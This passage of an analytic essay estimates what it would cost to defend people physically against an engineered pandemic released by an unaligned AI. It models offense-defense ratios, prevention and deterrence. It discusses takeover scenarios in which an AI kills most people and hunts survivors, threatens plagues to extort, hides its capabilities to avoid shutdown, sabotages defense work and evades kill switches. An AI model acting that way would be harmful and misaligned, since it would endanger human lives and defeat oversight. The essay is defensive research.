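Emergency supplies would keep essential services running while most people stayed at home. Respirators for a billion critical workers would cost $50 to $105 billion. Makeshift filters for their workplaces, at 100 square meters per worker, would cost another $31 to $63 billion, and an extra year of grain about $500 billion. These supplies would cost $0.6 to $0.7 trillion in total. Storing the grain, replacing old respirators and running the cheapest sewage-sequencing network would add about $50 billion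 a year.

An attack would add about $210 billion to run the workplace filters eight hours a day for a year, and $100 to $380 billion to vaccinate everyone against one pathogen. The stockpiles and one year of emergency would together cost $0.9 to $1.3 trillion.

Permanent indoor protection would add far-UVC lamps to every building, so that shared rooms would already be fairly safe when an outbreak began. The lamps would cost $4.6 trillion to install and $0.9 to $3.7 trillion a year to run, depending on how many hours a day they were on. Better worldwide monitoring of diseases, crops and the atmosphere would cost a little over $20 billion a year, too little to change the total much.

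Full isolation means people live behind barriers and eat food grown in tanks. The cheapest version combines the inflatable shelters, at $63 trillion, with food tanks, at $12 trillion. The most expensive replaces the shelters with BSL-4 housing.

| Level of protection | Cost to build | Share of 2026 world output | Yearly cost afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency supplies | $0.6–0.7 trillion | 0.5% | $0.05 trillion |
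| Permanent indoor protection | $5.2–5.3 trillion | 4% | $1.0–3.8 trillion |
| Full isolation in inflatable shelters | $75 trillion | 59% | $6.7 trillion |
| Full isolation in BSL-4 housing at a fifth of today's price | $127–212 trillion | 100–170% | $4–7 trillion |
| Full isolation in BSL-4 housing at today's price | $582–992 trillion | 460–790% | $19–33 trillion |

The yearly costs of full isolation are the roughest numbers here. They assume that shelters last ten years and that housing and tanks last thirty, and they leave out power, repairs and staff. The shelters' construction cost also leaves out labor. The food tanks would need about nine tenths of the world's natural gas, so money alone could not buy them. None of the three levels would protect forests or wild animals.

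### What the world already spends

World output was $118.2 trillion in 2025 and should reach $126.3 trillion in 2026, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Governments spent $2.9 trillion of the 2025 total, or 2.5%, on their militaries, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The emergency supplies would cost less than a quarter of one year's military spending to buy, and about six days' worth each year to maintain. Permanent indoor protection would cost between one third and four thirds of the military budget every year. The inflatable shelters and food tanks would cost the equivalent of 26 years of military spending.

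Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI, and during 2026 they announced plans to spend around $700 billion that year. Emergency stockpiles for the entire world would cost about as much as the companies planned to spend in 2026.

Covid-19 gives an idea of what a pandemic costs when people are poorly prepared. The world economy shrank by 2.7% in 2020, after growing by 3.0% the year before. If it had grown by 3% again, output would have been about $5 trillion higher in 2020 and about $2 trillion higher in 2021, even after the rebound. Buying the emergency supplies and using them for a year would cost less than a fifth of the $7 trillion lost over those two years.

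The lamps are harder to justify on these grounds. One pandemic like Covid every twenty years would cost about $350 billion a year in lost output, less than half the lowest running cost for lamps. The lamps would also prevent some colds and flu, and saving lives is worth more than the output those people would have produced. But most of the case for lamps in every building depends on the chance of something worse than Covid.

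Lost work could also cost far more than any equipment. If an outbreak kept so many people at home that output fell by a third for a year, the world would lose about $42 trillion. An attacker who could force such a shutdown every few years would do great economic damage even if nobody died, and a defender with only masks and grain would have to accept those losses. Carl Shulman argued during Covid that when isolation costs more than 10% of a year's output, it is worth spending 10% to stop the plague, and that for a disease over 100 times as lethal, it could be worth spending most of a year's output.

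### American biodefense budgets

The United States spends much less than this on biodefense. Congress provided $6.7 billion for civilian medical countermeasures and related work in fiscal year 2025, according to the *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) from ASPR, the federal agency that prepares for health emergencies. Broader definitions give larger totals. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) put federal spending on health security at almost $13 billion for 2017. Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance trade magazine, counted more than $20 billion for all agencies with a role in biodefense in 2024, before the 2025 cuts.

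ASPR and three other health agencies estimate that they need $66.9 billion over the five years to 2029, twice what they would get if funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026. The $33.5 billion gap is somewhat more than the $24 to $28 billion that emergency supplies would cost the United States if every country paid in proportion to its population. But the agencies want the money mainly for vaccines, drugs and factories, which would not provide the masks and filters people need while waiting for a vaccine.

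The agencies deliberately ignored competing priorities in their estimate, so it is closer to a wish list than a budget. It would raise funding for BARDA, the office that develops countermeasures, from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* (2026), Prashant Yadav, an expert on the supply of medical countermeasures, said that the plan lacked a cohesive strategy and that too many agencies shared responsibility.

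ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would instead cut the agency's budget by $355 million, to $3.3 billion. It would take $125 million from Project BioShield, which buys finished countermeasures, and $396 million from BARDA, though about $105 million of the BARDA money would move to another budget line. The $355 million would buy about 7 million respirators at $50 each. Congress may not agree to the cuts, since it slightly increased both programs' budgets for 2026 after the administration proposed large cuts.

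Some useful work is cheap. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. They estimate that a century of this protection would cost about $250 billion. However, they assumed that it would reduce the risk of human extinction by only 1%, because someone trying to cause extinction would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures.

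### How defense reduces growth

A simple model illustrates how these costs could affect long-run influence. It is not a forecast, and it assumes that influence is proportional to capital.

Suppose the defender starts with capital K₀, which earns a return r that the defender reinvests. If defense costs a fixed amount D each year, capital grows by rK − D a year, and after t years it is

K(t) = (K₀ − D/r)e^(rt) + D/r.

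This is the same as setting aside D/r at the start, using the earnings on it to pay for defense forever, and investing the rest. In the long run, the defender has a fraction

1 − D/(rK₀)

of what it would have had without an attacker.

Now suppose that defense always takes a share δ of investable income, however rich the defender becomes. Capital then grows at the lower rate (1 − δ)r, and the fraction left after t years is

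e^(−δrt).

This fraction keeps falling toward zero. The difference between the two cases is large even if the defender spends the same amount at first in both. The table assumes a return of 30% a year, far above any in history, and a defense that takes 10% of income in the first year. It also shows the share of all capital held by an unaligned AI that started with 1%, reinvested everything and paid nothing for its attacks.

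| Years | Left to the defender, fixed bill | AI's share, fixed bill | Left to the defender, constant share of income | AI's share, constant share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.1% | 0.74 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.1% | 0.55 | 1.8% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 1.1% | 0.41 | 2.4% |

By the twentieth year, a fixed defense bill takes only about 0.03% of income, because income has grown more than 360-fold, while a bill set at a constant share of income still takes 10%.

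In the constant-share case, the loss depends on how much the economy grows in total, not how fast. If capital would have grown by a factor G without an attacker, the defender keeps G^(−δ) of it. At a share of 10%, each tenfold increase in G reduces the fraction the defender keeps by about a fifth. Growth on Earth has limits. If energy use grew by 30% a year along with capital, it would reach 100 times today's level in about 15 years, enough for waste heat to warm the planet by about 3°C. If growth stopped there, the defender would keep 63% of what it would have had, and the AI's share would be 1.6%. Expansion into space would allow much more growth, and so a larger loss.

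### When the bill exceeds income

If D is greater than rK₀, defense costs more than the defender's capital earns, so the defender has to sell capital to pay for it. The next year's income is lower and the shortfall is larger. The money runs out after

(1/r) × ln[D/(D − rK₀)]

years. A bill 20% above income would exhaust the defender in six years at a 30% return, or in sixty years at 3%. If the bill exactly equaled income, the defender would survive but never grow, and any attacker that kept growing would eventually overtake it.

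The world currently invests about a quarter of its output, or roughly $33 trillion a year. Maintaining the emergency supplies would take less than 0.2% of that, and permanent indoor protection would take 3 to 12%. Replacing worn-out inflatable shelters and food tanks would take about 20%, and BSL-4 housing at today's price would take 59 to 100%. Around half of the $33 trillion only replaces old buildings and machines, so these percentages would roughly double as shares of the money available for growth. BSL-4 housing at today's price would cost more than all of that money.

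People could avoid much of this loss by consuming less. The most expensive version of permanent indoor protection costs $3.8 trillion a year, about 4% of what the world spends on everything other than investment. If households and governments gave up that 4%, investment would not fall and the defender would lose no long-run influence. Full isolation would require a much larger cut in consumption, and people who had already lost their jobs and freedom of movement might refuse to accept it.

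### Why the bill might stay fixed

The number of people grows slowly, and each person needs a limited amount of air, water and food, so a defender 100 times as rich would not have to filter 100 times as much air. Mass production would lower the price of lamps, respirators and sealed rooms, and robots could do jobs that now require people to leave home. Shulman expects advanced AI and robotics to make people so much richer that they might seal indoor air off from outdoor air just to breathe cleaner air. The extra cost of defense would then be small.

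Physical barriers also hold up well against a richer attacker. If a filter lets through one microbe in 1,000, two in a row should let through about one in a million. A defender facing ten times as many microbes therefore needs one more log of filtration (a further tenfold reduction), not ten times as many filters. An attacker whose resources grew by 30% a year could increase its release tenfold roughly every eight years. The defender would have to add one log in that time, while its own income also rose tenfold. In the inflatable shelter, filters and ducts that already provide 14 logs account for only about a twelfth of the cost of materials.

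### Why the bill might keep rising

An attacker could get around the filters by damaging power supplies, tearing walls or infecting people as they pass through a doorway. Protection against these attacks does not improve tenfold with each extra filter. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has raised the more extreme possibility that destroying any fixed location becomes easy, in which case a sealed house would be little help and people could stay safe only by moving quickly and unpredictably.

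Medical defenses are even more likely to become a constant share of income, because each new pathogen may need its own vaccine. Vaccinating everyone against one new disease a year would cost 0.1 to 0.3% of current world output, and vaccinating them against ten would cost 1 to 3%. If an attacker released new diseases in proportion to its wealth, the cost of vaccination would grow as fast as that wealth.

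Governments also tend to prepare for the attack they have just suffered. After the anthrax letters of 2001, annual US biodefense spending rose from about $700 million to about $4 billion in a year, and to nearly $8 billion by 2005. Much of the money went to defenses against anthrax. A congressional investigation later found that nearly half of the national stockpile's budget had been spent on one anthrax vaccine for a decade. An attacker that watched these purchases could choose a different weapon, and the defender would have to keep buying protection against old threats as well as new ones.

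The most likely outcome is a mixture. The cost of masks, filters and stored food should fall as a share of income, while the cost of vaccines and of guarding against sabotage could grow as fast as the attacker does. The long-run loss would then depend mostly on those last two costs, even if they were a small part of the bill at the start.

### The offense-defense ratio

The offense-defense ratio is the number of units of effort a defender needs to cancel one unit of an attacker's effort. At a ratio of 10, an attacker who spends $1 million forces the defender to spend $10 million.

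We can use it to work out when an attack pays. Let H be the humans' capital, U the unaligned AI's capital, A the amount the AI spends on attacks each year, and ρ the offense-defense ratio. The AI's capital grows at r − A/U, because money spent on attacks is not available for investment, and the humans' capital grows at r − ρA/H. The humans fall behind only if

ρ > H/U.

When humans hold 99% of resources and the AI holds 1%, the break-even ratio of defense spending to attack spending is 99. Suppose the AI spends a tenth of its income on attacks, with a 30% return. At a ratio of 10, the humans need only about 1% of their income for defense, and after 20 years the AI's share has fallen from 1% to 0.6%. At a ratio of 100, the shares hardly change. At a ratio of 200, defense takes 20% of the humans' income at first and all of it after about 19 years, because each loss leaves them less able to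 afford defense against the next attack. By year 20, the AI has about 6%, and the humans run out of capital about three years later.

A poor attacker therefore needs a much better ratio than a rich one. If the AI held 10% of resources, it would gain by attacking at any ratio above 9. The larger the humans' lead, the less such attacks threaten the strategy-stealing assumption.

The relevant ratio here is the defender's additional spending to the attacker's additional spending, which can be very different from the average ratio. Creating mirror bacteria might cost about $500 million, while inflatable shelters and food tanks for everyone would cost $75 trillion, or 150,000 times as much. But the same shelters would also keep out a second strain, so if the attacker spent another $500 million, the defender would have to spend almost nothing more. The defender's total bill can therefore be fixed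 even if the ratio for the first attack is enormous, provided the defender can pay that bill once.

### The exchange between Barak and Greenblatt

Nobody has measured the offense-defense ratio for engineered pathogens. The most explicit public guesses come from a discussion under *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI. Barak and Greenblatt were debating whether people could win a war against a rogue AI.

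Barak argued that the ratio is finite. If 50 biology experts were trying to do as much damage as possible and 5,000 were trying to foresee and prevent it, he thought the defenders would have a good chance. He also thought the ratio changes with the attacker's goal. Killing 99% of people would probably be at least ten times as hard as killing 90%, because the last survivors are the hardest to reach.

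Greenblatt agreed that the ratio is neither infinite nor constant, but thought it was probably above 10 for an attack that killed 90% of people. It could plausibly be much more than 100 during some intermediate period of technological development. He guessed that preventing mirror bacteria from killing more than 30% of people could take over 5,000 experts, since nobody has a clear plan for a full defense. Mirror-image antibiotics might keep people alive, but they would not save most large plants. He thought killing 99% of people would be only about twice as hard as killing 90%.

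Another participant doubted that 50 experts could manage such an attack, and expected people to find a way to counter it. Barak suggested that governments could hand out gas masks and order people to stay at home for weeks or months while experts looked for a solution. Greenblatt replied that this would not help much against mirror bacteria and might do harm.

All of these numbers are guesses. Barak said he was not a biology expert and was not sure that intelligence was what limited either side. The number of experts is also a poor measure of effort when the defender's main problem is manufacturing. Five thousand scientists could design a good respirator but could not make or deliver a billion of them.

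Even so, the range of guesses matters. Barak's example has 100 defenders for each attacker, almost exactly the advantage people have with 99% of resources. An AI with the other 1% would lose ground by attacking if the true ratio is nearer 10, but gain if it is well over 100. Greenblatt also pointed out that a takeover does not require killing everyone. In his example, an AI with 0.1% of resources that destroyed 99.95% of its adversaries would have about twice as much as the survivors.

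Greenblatt was more optimistic about the distant future. He guessed that once technology reaches its limits, defense would not be at a great disadvantage, though it might require very costly measures, such as having everyone live in something like a BSL-4 laboratory or exist as software copies of their minds. His view implies that people might eventually be able to afford this defense, but only after a period in which they cannot.

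### How the ratio changes with spending

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described a similar pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their models of ground invasions and software attacks, higher spending by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later. An invader with a few more troops can find a gap in a thinly guarded border, but the gaps disappear once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole border.

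A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same chance x of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker is left with an average of

100x(1 − x)

flaws to exploit. That is 9 flaws if each side finds 10% of them, 25 if each finds half, 9 again at 90%, and only 1 at 99%. More effort by both sides helps the attacker until they have found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

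Protection against contagious disease could follow the same pattern. If each infected person would normally infect six others, masks and lamps that prevented half of infections would cut this to three, and nearly everyone would still catch the disease. If they prevented 90%, each person would infect 0.6 others on average and the outbreak would die out. A defender could therefore spend a great deal for little benefit until nearly every shared room was covered, after which another outbreak of the same kind would pose little threat.

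It is less clear that the pattern holds for biology in general. A company can fix a software flaw for every user, but nobody can update eight billion people's immune systems so easily. A commenter under *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) thought defense should win in cybersecurity but saw no such assurance for biology, because an attacker could target the entire living world. Adding filters closes gaps in the protection of buildings, but forests and soils would still have gaps at any level of spending that now seems possible.

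### Growth and the dangerous years

Rapid growth would make even full isolation affordable. The IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Portugal Global's *Global Economy in Crosscurrents of War and Technology* (2026). At 3% a year, the inflatable shelters and food tanks would cost less than a tenth of annual output after about 60 years, and the most expensive BSL-4 housing would after about 145. At 30% a year, this would take 6 years for the shelters and tanks and about 15 for the housing. After 20 years of 30% growth, the whole $992 trillion would be about a week's output.

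These times assume that prices stay the same and that growth makes everything easier to build, including air filters and food tanks. But software companies could grow quickly while construction stayed slow. Current factories would take about five years to make enough improvised filters for just the world's critical infrastructure, so a defender that suddenly became rich would still have to wait for the filters.

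Attackers may also gain new abilities before defenders gain the wealth to protect against them. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that nobody can make an extinction-level pathogen today, but that general scientific progress will eventually make it possible. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, this will happen much sooner, leaving governments less time to prepare. On this view, the risk rises from almost nothing as soon as an attack becomes possible, so whether offense or defense is easier hardly matters at first.

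One reader objected that this assumes AI will speed up biology but not the work of managing its dangers. The objection is fair, since the same AI could design better filters and help detect outbreaks. Shulman thinks that if defenses improve and spread fast enough, there might be no dangerous period. He also expects people to spend more as the threat becomes more obvious. But an intelligent attacker would have good reason to hide the threat until it was ready to attack.

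Growth of 30% a year would probably require robots that do most physical work, including building more robots. With those robots, sealed housing would be cheap and fewer people would have to leave it. The robots would also bring the world closer to the self-sustaining industry that an unaligned AI needs to survive without people. Full protection could therefore first become affordable in the same years that a plague stops being dangerous to the AI that releases it.

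## Cheaper courses than guarding everyone everywhere

Emergency supplies for the whole world would cost $0.6 to $0.7 trillion, and full isolation would cost at least $75 trillion, mostly because both have to cover 8.2 billion people. A defender could spend much less by stopping attackers before they act, deterring them, or protecting fewer people. It could also try to store people or copy their minds so that a plague could not permanently destroy them.

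### Stopping the attacker first

Christiano's point that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying it applies well to biological weapons. If people and their aligned AI hold 99% of the world's resources, they own most of the laboratories, DNA suppliers and chip factories that an attacker would need. Guarding those facilities takes far less equipment than protecting everyone from airborne pathogens.

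DNA suppliers are an obvious place to start, because many attackers would have to order DNA from them. The Belfer Center recommends that US law require suppliers to check both the customer and the sequence. The check would cover what the sequence does as well as whether it matches a known pathogen, since an AI could write a dangerous sequence that appears on no list. Similar rules would cover benchtop machines that print DNA. The Center also recommends safety rules for cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers and would suit an AI that has no robots of its own.

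Governments could also track advanced chips, guard trained models against theft and require AI systems to be tested before release. AI companies are building kill switches, but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

Inspections cost far less than masks and shelters. The organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons spends roughly €80 million a year. A biological inspectorate ten times that size would cost about $0.9 billion a year, around a fiftieth of the upkeep of the emergency supplies. But biology is harder to inspect, because the same tanks can grow a vaccine or a weapon. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also bans such weapons without providing for inspectors.

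The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2026) recalls in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* that the Soviet Union signed that treaty but kept its weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of researchers over several decades. For decades, the government also hid a 1971 smallpox outbreak in the city of Aralsk, which researchers later linked to a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Much of what outsiders learned about the program came from defectors. An AI's automated laboratory could be far smaller and would have no staff to defect.

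### Whether prevention has to be nearly perfect

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a chance s of getting past the controls, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If controls stopped 99% of attempts, 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance of producing at least one release. Controls that stopped 99.9% would cut that to about 10%. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem, because the defender has to secure many weak points and the attacker needs only one success.

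If every failed attempt exposes the attacker and the defender then shuts it down, a single AI facing the 99% controls has only about a 1% chance of success, however many attempts it planned. So prevention has to be nearly perfect against a hundred separate attackers, or against one that can fail without being exposed. For example, if a supplier merely rejects a suspicious order, the customer can try another supplier.

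An unaligned AI whose only goal is to grow is easier to control. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a population of AI systems in which those that keep more resources spread faster. Aligned systems leave people a share of their resources, while misaligned ones leave nothing. Misaligned systems spread only if monitors take, on average, a smaller share of their resources than aligned systems leave to people. If aligned systems left people 30% and monitors confiscated everything from the misaligned systems they caught, catching a little over 30% of the misaligned systems would be enough to stop them from spreading.

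That result depends on who does the monitoring. If the monitors come from the same AI population, they catch fewer offenders as misaligned systems spread among them. If the monitors catch 60% of offenders at first, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than half of the population (1 − 0.3/0.6). Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside that population.

A catch rate of 40% could keep unaligned AI from outgrowing everyone else but be almost useless against a plague. Mirror bacteria are the extreme case because one release might be irreversible, so the controls would have to hold for as long as anyone could make the bacteria.

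### Threatening the machines

An attacker that depends on power plants and chip factories has something to lose, so people could try to deter it by threatening to cut off its supplies or destroy its data centers. Such a threat costs little if nobody has to carry it out.

In Mohseni's model, human leverage over an AI is the sum of the fraction of its output the AI would lose without human cooperation and the damage people could do if relations broke down, as a fraction of that same output. An AI that does not care about people has reason to leave them as well off as they were before AI only if this sum exceeds the share of resources people need for that. Say people need 20%, the AI would lose 15% without them, and they could destroy another 10%. The total of 25% is enough. If the AI became ten times as productive and people could do no more damage than before, the 10% would shrink to 1%, and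 the total of 16% would fall short. Mohseni assumes without proof that the power to do damage will grow more slowly than AI does.

People also have leverage only if they control something the AI cannot get elsewhere. If three countries made advanced chips and one refused to sell, the AI would buy from the other two, so a threat to withhold chips would work only if all three countries joined in it.

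It works worst against an AI that has already spread. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three things the United States could do alone and at short notice: set off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the internet, or release a specialized AI to hunt the rogue one. A single explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometers to a strong pulse, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centers may have similar shielding. Power grids might fail, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for an attack on them.

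The other two options looked little better. Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services, and some traffic would probably still get through by alternative routes. The hunting AI might itself escape control. Vermeer concluded that no existing tool is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention more important. The study left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, which could still deter an AI whose machines are in known places.

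A hidden attacker may not fear punishment. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, point out that weapons work can look like legitimate science, that its effects may be delayed, and that investigators often struggle to establish who was responsible. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises on advanced AI had the same problem when they played the US president's top security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. The Belfer Center proposes a national library of the traces that different laboratories leave when they engineer an organism. The library would help most against laboratories whose earlier work is on file, so it would help less against a secret AI laboratory, which would have none.

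An AI built purely to kill would ignore threats even if people found it. Another AI might expect people to shut it down whatever it did, so a threat would give it no reason to behave well. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), argues that such failures of commitment are especially likely between people and AI, as are mistakes about the other side's strength. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned AI that valued continuing to operate would have a reason to hide its abilities, which could lead people to misjudge its strength.

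### Threats in the other direction

A hostile AI might gain more by threatening a plague than by releasing one. To succeed, it would have to convince people that it would attack if they refused and hold back if they complied. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that tools for making binding promises, which could help AI agents cooperate, could also make threats more believable. Ransomware, for example, works better when victims trust the hacker to restore their data after payment. One of Mohseni's main proposals is to bind an AI to future terms, so anyone who builds tools for this also has to consider extortion.

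Partial protection lowers what a victim would be willing to pay. Suppose an attack would cost L, people think there is a chance c that the AI would carry it out if they refused, and protection prevents a fraction m of the harm. Refusing then costs them, on average,

c(1 − m)L,

and they have no reason to pay more than that. Take the $42 trillion that the world would lose if output fell by a third for a year, and a c of one half. Without protection, people might pay up to $21 trillion. If masks, filters and stored food prevented four fifths of the loss, the limit would drop to $4.2 trillion. The AI would also achieve less by attacking, while still risking discovery, so c itself might fall. At one in ten, the limit would be $0.84 trillion. These sums leave out deaths, which would raise all of the limits.

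The limits should be lower, because giving in strengthens the extortionist. If people gave up just 1% of their resources, an AI that started with 1% of the world's resources would nearly double its holdings and could then make a worse threat.

How the protection is spread also matters. If four fifths of people were completely safe and the remaining 1.6 billion had no protection, the AI could direct its threat at them. If everyone's risk were instead reduced by four fifths, the AI would have no unprotected group to threaten.

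The Belfer Center proposes a strategy based on this logic, called deterrence by resilience. It aims to make adversaries doubt that an attack would succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage. Blocking attacks and punishing attackers contribute to this, but the Center considers them increasingly insufficient now that more people can obtain the technology. The strategy adds early detection, fast treatment and quick recovery, so that attackers gain little even if they do some damage. It is designed mainly for human adversaries. Its reasoning also applies to an AI that wants long-run influence, but not to one that would be satisfied with the damage alone.

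### Islands and bunkers

If the goal were only to keep humanity going, a defender could protect a small group. At the prices given earlier, about $7,700 per person for an inflatable shelter and $1,500 per person for food tanks, a refuge for a million people would cost about $9 billion before labor.

An island can get some of the same protection from a quarantine. In 1918, American Samoa turned ships away and had no deaths from the influenza pandemic. Neighboring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. A quarantine stops a disease that travels with passengers, but would do little against mirror bacteria arriving on the wind or on birds. The islanders would also need to manage for years without imported fuel, medicine or spare parts.

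Unlike a natural disease, a hostile AI could search for survivors. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, quotes such a case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). It comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's worse ending, an AI kills most people with biological weapons and then sends drones after those in bunkers and submarines. Hiding a million people from an enemy with satellites would be very hard, so somebody outside would have to defend them.

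With an aligned AI outside, a refuge might preserve some human influence over the outside world as well as the species. The AI could run and protect automated factories for the survivors, who could still give it instructions. If the factories still needed millions of workers, they would stop, and the survivors would have little influence outside the refuge.

### Storing people or copying their minds

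Christiano thought that storing people for later revival would be workable but unwelcome, and almost certainly unnecessary. It would at least give an aligned AI the principal it needs, since revived people could still say what they wanted.

People's brains could be preserved for later revival, though nobody can yet revive one. Cryonics organizations freeze people after death in the hope that someone will learn how, and one in the United States charges $28,000. At that price, storing everyone would cost about $230 trillion, more than three times as much as inflatable shelters and food tanks. Mass storage could be far cheaper, because 8.2 billion brains would fit into a cube about 220 meters on each side, but a store that small would be easy to destroy or capture. In *AI 2027*, the hostile AI scans its victims' brains for later study or revival, so it would decide whether anyone was revived.

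Emulation, or running a detailed copy of a person's mind on a computer, would let people go on living in the meantime. It would also remove the asymmetry behind the problem, since a plague would harm neither side. Buterin imagines people moving into robot bodies, with backups streaming to another robot on Mars. The technology is a long way off. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and emulating it would take more than a wiring diagram.

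Emulated people would face other dangers, since an attacker could hack them, alter them or cut their power. They would also compete with the AI for chips. Many people doubt that a copy of their mind would be them. Anyone who refused to be copied for that reason would still need clean air, and a government that made copying compulsory would destroy the biological lives that some of its citizens most wanted to keep.

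### Who comes first

Critical workers have the best claim to the first masks, because everyone else depends on their work. The people they live with should probably come next, since a worker who is protected on shift can still catch the disease at home. After that, the most useful places to protect are crowded homes and poor districts, where staying in offers little safety. Protecting the people there also helps those who are already well equipped, because an outbreak lasts longest where protection is weakest.

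A refuge is harder to justify in the same way. A million places would cover about one person in 8,200, and the people inside would do nothing to keep the others alive. An AI whose principal is humanity would fail it by saving a chosen few and abandoning the rest. Leaders with a guaranteed place would also have less reason, before an attack, to pay for everyone else's masks. Mohseni finds a similar split in a computed example. A small group that controls what the AI depends on stays as well off as before until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else needs a well-aligned AI much sooner. How the others fare then depends on how that group treats them.

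A lottery within each necessary profession would be fairer than selling places or reserving them for officials. The objection is also much weaker if the refuge is added to general protection. At $9 billion, the refuge would add only about 1.5% to the cost of emergency supplies for the world.

### Buterin's case for ordinary defenses

Buterin thinks *AI 2027* makes killing everyone look too easy. The scenario gives its leading AI extraordinary powers by 2030 but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they are today, even though it includes cures for cancer and aging by then. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

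He estimates what such defenses could do by multiplying their separate effects. Better air might cut transmission fourfold, quick notice to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. He gives a range of 10- to 20-fold and says it would stop every airborne disease that exists today, even measles. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would lower this to between 0.7 and 1, just enough to stop the spread, but a tenfold cut would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and the disease would keep spreading. The threefold gain from quick notice also requires a test that recognizes a new pathogen within hours, whereas sequencing sewage now takes one to two weeks.

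Buterin argues that an AI already in a powerful position would hesitate to attack if the attack was likely to fail even partly. He does not expect people to come through a war with such an AI unharmed, and his estimate leaves out mirror life and tiny killer drones. He prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves," because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against people.

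He names three conditions for success. Local authorities must run physical security, and no single AI may control them. The attacker must be unable to hack all the defenses at once, which he thinks is achievable because AI can also find and remove software flaws before release. The attacker must also be unable to persuade people that they need no defense, so he wants individuals and officials to have AI advisers that are loyal to them.

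The best reply is in Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and the discussion below it. In the scenario's worse ending, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so no loyal advisers exist, and the only systems able to build advanced defenses are the ones planning the attack. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, added that these systems could fail to produce a crucial defense or produce a poor version of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, doubted that people would prepare in time, since even Covid had not led to massive investment in defenses.

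Tom Davidson, another participant, thought people might catch such sabotage. A company's staff could ask their AI for its 50 best ideas for defense and ask human experts for another 50. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo answered that employees would never agree on whether an omission was sinister or just a difference of opinion. He also feared that an aligned AI six months behind would lose, while Davidson thought six months mattered little when factories and other infrastructure take years to build. Buterin himself had explained in an earlier 80,000 Hours recording that if AI growth keeps speeding up, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead.

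Kokotajlo's reply is convincing if every powerful AI is misaligned, but if people hold 99% of resources and have aligned AI to manage them, Buterin's second-strongest AI exists and may even be the strongest. Part of the objection also does not apply to simple equipment. Anyone can check a filter with a cheap particle counter, and a mask already in a cupboard works without an AI's cooperation. A vaccine or an implant designed by an AI would be much harder to check.

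Kokotajlo pointed out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor is impractical. Masks are more practical than body armor, but there is no practical way to shield forests and soils, so their defenders have little choice but to go after the attackers.

### What still needs masks and filters

Prevention and physical protection multiply each other's effect. If 100 separate attackers each try once and controls stop 99% of attempts, the chance of at least one uncontained release is 63%. Adding defenses that contain nine out of ten releases cuts that chance to about 10%, the same as controls that stop 99.9% of attempts would achieve alone. An intelligent attacker would look for a pathogen that defeats both the controls and the defenses, so the real gain would be smaller. Deterrence by resilience needs the same stockpiles as physical protection,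 because an attacker that sees empty warehouses has no reason to expect an attack to fail.

A refuge can replace universal protection only for someone who cares about the species and not the people in it. For everyone else, it is a cheap backup in case other defenses fail.

Emulating people's minds on computers could replace masks and filters, but only once the technology works and only for people who accept it. Emulated people would depend on guarded data centers and power plants, as the attacker does, so each side could threaten to destroy the other's.
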